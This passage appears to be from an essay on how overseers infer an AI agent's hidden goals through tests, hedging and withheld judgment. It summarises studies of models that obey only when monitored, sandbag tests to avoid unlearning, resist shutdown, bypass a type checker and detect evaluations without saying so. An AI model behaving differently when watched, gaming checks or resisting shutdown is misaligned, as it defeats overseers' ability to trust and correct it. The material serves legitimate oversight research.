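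Some differences between overseers and study participants favor showing overseers a list. Compared with a single recommendation, sets of options helped most with hard, distorted photos and complex heart traces, and overseers mostly need help with hard cases. Overseers can also spend days on a decision and ask for more evidence, whereas participants had to choose a label using only what they were shown.

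Researchers could test this directly with models whose goals they have planted. They could randomly assign overseers to see the best explanation, the strict frontier, a short list with near-ties, or a posterior. Each overseer would then predict what the model does in a situation where the candidate goals lead to different behavior, and the researchers would not tell them afterward whether they were right. Some lists should leave out the planted goal, to measure how often overseers notice that none of the candidates is right.

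## Testing, hedging or withholding judgment instead of choosing

The coding agent's overseer can't tell from the record whether the agent wants to satisfy the user's request (D) or to win the approval of whoever reviews its work (G). The overseer could test the agent, make a decision acceptable under both goals, or withhold judgment, instead of picking the goal that looks right.

### A task that nobody will review

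D and G predict the same behavior as long as a competent person reviews the work. A useful test therefore needs a task that the agent expects nobody to review, such as fixing a bug that no automated test covers in a project without reviewers. The agent should fix the bug properly if D is true, but has little reason to if G is true.

The record so far makes D four times as probable as G. Suppose each goal gives a probability of 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.1 to the other one. Then

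new odds of D over G = old odds × P(result | D) / P(result | G)

If the agent fixes the bug properly, the odds become 4 × 0.9/0.1, or 36 to 1 for D. If it cuts corners, they become 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 4/9, or 9 to 4 for G. One bad result therefore reverses the ranking, but D still has a 31% probability. A second bad result would put G ahead by 81 to 4 if it were independent of the first. But an agent that cut corners because it misread the project's instructions would probably do so again, so the second result would add little.

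In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with a model they had trained. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the goal of helping as many people as possible over time. They also taught it how oversight works, without showing it any examples of behaving differently when watched. Then they trained it on three simulated jobs in which company rules required it to serve some users badly. In one, it had to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one. The training rewarded following the rules, and every session was monitored, so "always obey" and "obey only when monitored" earned the same reward.

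A file that the model could read showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Before the reward training, the model obeyed 1 to 18 percentage points more often in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, depending on the job. Afterward, the gap was 43 to 95 points. An overseer who saw only the monitored sessions could not have detected the gap.

However, the gap alone doesn't identify the goal behind it. Before the reward training, a control model without the implanted goal had a larger gap in the sales job. It obeyed in 47% of monitored sessions and 12% of unmonitored ones, compared with 10% and 0% for the model with the goal. According to a language model that judged their reasoning, the control mostly obeyed to follow company policy, while the other model mostly obeyed so that it could stay in service and help future users. Neither motive is a wish for the reviewer's approval.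 A result that matches G also supports every other goal that predicts the same action, and odds of 9 to 4 compare G only with D.

### Testing explanations of real behavior

Researchers who investigate a model's suspicious behavior often find that confusion explains it better than a hidden goal does. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied an arithmetic test whose documentation warned that models scoring above 50% would go through unlearning instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 could score almost 100%, but scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, as if to protect itself. Its reasoning suggested that it had read a sentence about checking whether it could be deployed as an instruction to score low. After the researchers removed that sentence and made other edits, the rate fell to 4.2%, and for OpenAI's o3 it fell from 31.6% to 0%.

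Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores. But their edits also lengthened the documentation, made the warning less prominent, and added a note that models would not see it. A model that wanted to avoid unlearning might also have scored higher after these edits because it overlooked or discounted the warning. Changing only the ambiguous sentence would have been a cleaner test.

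Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through a set of math problems, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The model complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs with an earlier instruction to allow the shutdown. Once the instructions said that shutdown took priority over the math, it complied every time, even when they also said that a newer model would replace it. A model that resisted in more than 0.3% of such runs would have been unlikely to comply in all 1,000. This is strong evidence against a drive to survive that overrides clear instructions.

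A commenter objected that the model may still have reasoned that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but cared more about explicit instructions. The clarified instructions can't rule this out, because both explanations predict full compliance. The researchers then tried asking for shutdown after the model had submitted its answers, and it again complied every time. That counts against a general wish to survive, but not against a tendency to resist shutdown when a task is unfinished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, that resistance varied with the wording and placement of the instructions. An overseer should therefore try several wordings before drawing a conclusion.

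An overseer can learn more by varying the amount of something than by switching it on or off. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a type checker in 13% of runs instead of fixing many existing errors. If the model was avoiding work, it should bypass the checker less often when there are fewer errors, and it did. If it believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes advise others to leave them, but it never did.

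The researchers also tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that if it knew, it would choose the narrower option more often after taking a shortcut. It didn't, but they warn that it may have recognized the test, misunderstood the options or been unwilling to hide its work, so the result doesn't establish that the model thought the shortcut was acceptable.

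### Choosing the most informative test

*Optimal experiment design* is the practice of choosing, before running any test, the one that should teach the most. A common measure is the expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

With odds of 4 to 1 between D and G, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. Testing the system on the bug that nobody will review would reduce this by 0.36 bits on average. A test in which each goal gave its own action a probability of only 0.6 would reduce it by about 0.02 bits, so an overseer with time for one test should choose the unreviewed bug.

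*Active inverse reinforcement learning* uses this idea to infer rewards. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the system chooses scenarios for a human to demonstrate and collects long demonstrations instead of asking about one action at a time.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the system choose among environments that differ in layout or physics. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. After each demonstration, the system re-estimates the weights. For each environment, it then calculates how much the demonstrator's behavior there would depend on each combination of weights. It chooses the environment that should reveal the most about the combinations it knows least about.

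Villin and colleagues tried this on sets of 100 random mazes with three goal squares of different value. The method's reward estimates after 20 demonstrations were as useful for planning as those the system got from 100 demonstrations by taking the mazes in turn. The version with mathematical guarantees, which takes the mazes in turn for the first third of its budget, caught up with the faster version after about 60 demonstrations.

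The method often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal square. When these mazes were open, the demonstrator moved at random, which showed that it valued all the other squares equally. Impossible tasks can also be informative about AI agents, and they helped METR explain the attack on Hugging Face.

More demonstrations can't reveal something that none of the available environments tests. Villin and colleagues prove that part of the error in a new environment may never shrink for this reason. If every task the overseer can set has a reviewer, none of them will separate D from G. Some pairs of goal and planner can't be distinguished from one another by any observation of behavior. The method also assumes that the demonstrator pursues the same reward in every environment, but an AI system that recognizes a test may act differently in it.

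### When the system recognizes the test

Suppose an agent with goal G suspects a hidden reviewer in half of the supposedly unreviewed tasks, and in those tasks behaves as it would under D. Its chance of fixing the bug properly rises from 10% to 50%. A proper fix would then raise the odds for D from 4:1 to only 7.2:1, rather than 36:1. If the agent always suspected a reviewer, a proper fix would leave the odds at 4:1.

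Bad behavior in a test can mislead too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions a study by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognized that they were being tested for a particular bad action and deliberately did it.

An overseer could try to check whether the system noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured this in six open-weight models. A simple classifier could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations using the models' activations. But in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, a judge found no sign that the model knew it was being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the signal in the activations and the judge's score was always below 0.19.

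This suggests that a model can detect a test without mentioning it. The low correlation is weak evidence, though, because all the prompts in that comparison came from one benchmark and almost all the answers scored zero. With so little variation, even two good measures could appear unrelated. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume a model failed to detect a test just because it didn't mention it.

### Decisions that work under both goals

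Engineers can build hedging into an agent. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer had certain training situations in mind and chose a reward that worked well in them, so the agent shouldn't take it literally everywhere else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the probability that a designer who really wants r would write the reward w:

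P(w | r) = exp(β V(w, r)) / Σ exp(β V(w′, r))

V(w, r) is the amount of r that an agent trained on w would earn in the training environment. The sum covers every reward w′ the designer could have written, and a higher β means a more careful designer. Combining this likelihood with a prior over r gives a posterior over what the designer wants.

For example, when only customers could apply the support agent's label, rewarding the label worked equally well whether the designer wanted labels or wanted problems solved. An agent that hedges would therefore keep solving problems under the three-day rule, because solving them also earns the label.

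*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximizing the reward under the worst candidate or comparing rewards with a baseline. A baseline helps because adding a constant to one candidate's rewards can make that candidate look worse without changing the behavior it favors. The inference assumes that the designer's reward leads to nearly optimal behavior in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states. If the agent was exploiting the reward there, the method could infer the wrong intention.

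An overseer can hedge in a similar way to inverse reward design, although that method infers what the designer wants and the overseer wants to know the agent's goals. Under each candidate, the *regret* of a decision is how much worse its outcome is than the best available one. *Minimax regret* chooses the decision whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. The table uses invented values for the company that runs the coding agent.

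| Decision | Value if D | Value if G | Regret if D | Regret if G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use its work without review | 100 | −200 | 0 | 260 |
| review all its work | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Review takes time, but it gives an agent that seeks approval a reason to do good work. The largest regret with review is 30, compared with 260 without it, so review is the minimax-regret choice.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply such a rule to every reward that fits the data. They recommend reporting the worst-case loss that remains, which here is 30 points. If the company can accept losing 30 points, it can make this decision without knowing whether the agent's goal is D or G. If it can't accept that loss, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more data, or accepting weaker guarantees when no more data can be collected.

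They use the worst case because they have no probabilities for the rewards. An overseer who has probabilities should usually use them. At odds of 4 to 1 against G, review averages 68 points and no review averages 40. After one proper fix of an unreviewed bug, the odds are 36 to 1 against G. Review then averages 70 and no review averages 92, so the overseer should stop reviewing everything. Minimax regret would still choose review, because it ignores the odds. With these values, review is better only if the probability of G is above about 10%.

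Ignoring the odds also lets one far-fetched candidate decide the outcome. Suppose the company could also switch the agent off, which has a value of 0. Someone then adds the candidate "it wants to plant flaws that no reviewer will find", with a probability of one in a million. If this were true, the company would lose 1,000 points without review and 900 with it.

| Decision | Regret if D | Regret if G | Regret if it plants flaws | Largest regret |
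|---|---|---|---|---|
| use its work without review | 0 | 260 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| review all its work | 30 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| switch it off | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

An overseer who uses minimax regret now switches the agent off. This gives up about 68 points on average to avoid an expected loss of less than a thousandth of a point. Switching off has the higher average value only if the chance of sabotage is above about 7%. The overseer should therefore first exclude candidates whose probability is too low to matter given the harm they could do.

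Hedging can also stop the overseer from learning more. Reviewing everything works as a hedge because the agent behaves well under review whichever of the two goals it has, so months of good work under full review are weak evidence of which goal that is. The overseer could learn more while keeping most of the protection by occasionally giving the agent a task with no sign of a reviewer, then checking the result before anyone uses it. Doing this often might teach later models to expect hidden checks.

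### When to withhold judgment

Sometimes the remaining candidates call for different decisions, and no available test separates them well. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model. Because the model had said so often that it was being evaluated, the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A favorable verdict could have led others to trust the model on the basis of those tests.

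Withholding judgment is worth its cost if

chance that new evidence changes the decision × average gain when it does > cost of waiting

With the values in the two-goal table and odds of 4 to 1, the overseer would choose review. The test with the unreviewed bug has a 74% chance of showing a proper fix, in which case the overseer would switch to no review and gain about 22 points on average. The test is worth about 16 points, so the overseer should wait for it only if the delay loses fewer points than that. Even knowing the agent's goal for certain would be worth only 24 points.

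The test loses all of this value if an agent with goal G would suspect a hidden reviewer half the time, because the overseer would then choose review whatever the result. Even after a proper fix, G would have a probability of 12%, above the 10% at which review is the better choice. Two independent tests could change the decision, but an agent that suspects a reviewer in one may well suspect one in the other.

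An overseer who withholds judgment still has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. Continuing full review would be reasonable here, since it does little harm whichever of the two goals the agent has. The overseer should also state which candidates remain, what evidence would distinguish them and when they will revisit the decision. Otherwise a company could treat the lack of a verdict as permission to continue indefinitely.

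### What a person's choice adds

A person's choice between D and G is evidence about the agent only if that choice depends on which goal the agent has. Suppose an engineer would pick D in 80% of cases where D is right and in 20% of cases where G is right. Picking D would then raise the odds in favor of D from 4:1 to 16:1. If the engineer would pick D 80% of the time whichever goal is right, the odds would stay at 4:1.

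A person's choice could be informative if they know how the agent was trained. If training also scored work that the agent thought nobody would check, it would have penalized the behavior that G predicts. An engineer who knows this has a good reason to favor D that description length and fit don't capture. The engineer doesn't have that reason if someone monitored every training session, as in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment. The engineer should give the reason as well as the choice, so that others can check it. If the engineer based the choice on the same log used to compute the scores, adding the choice to the odds counts the log twice.

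The stakes should affect what the overseer does, but not how probable the overseer thinks each goal is. If unreviewed work under G would lose the company 400 points instead of 200, the probability of G above which review is the better choice would fall from 10% to about 6%, but the agent would be no more likely to have goal G. An overseer who picks G "to be safe" may make the right decision, but a colleague could mistake that choice for evidence about the agent.

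Other choices express only a preference. Someone may pick D because it is easier to read, or because they hoped the agent would have that goal. Under Jeon and colleagues' formula, a choice is evidence about what the chooser wants. If the designers pick "satisfy the user's request" from a list, they show which goal they intended. That would be useful for training the next version, but the overseer learns little from it about the current agent's goal.

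People can also contribute explanations that aren't on the list. *Why did my model do that* describes a case where DeepSeek R1 deceived to stay consistent with earlier behavior the researchers had invented for it. The other models in the study did not do this.
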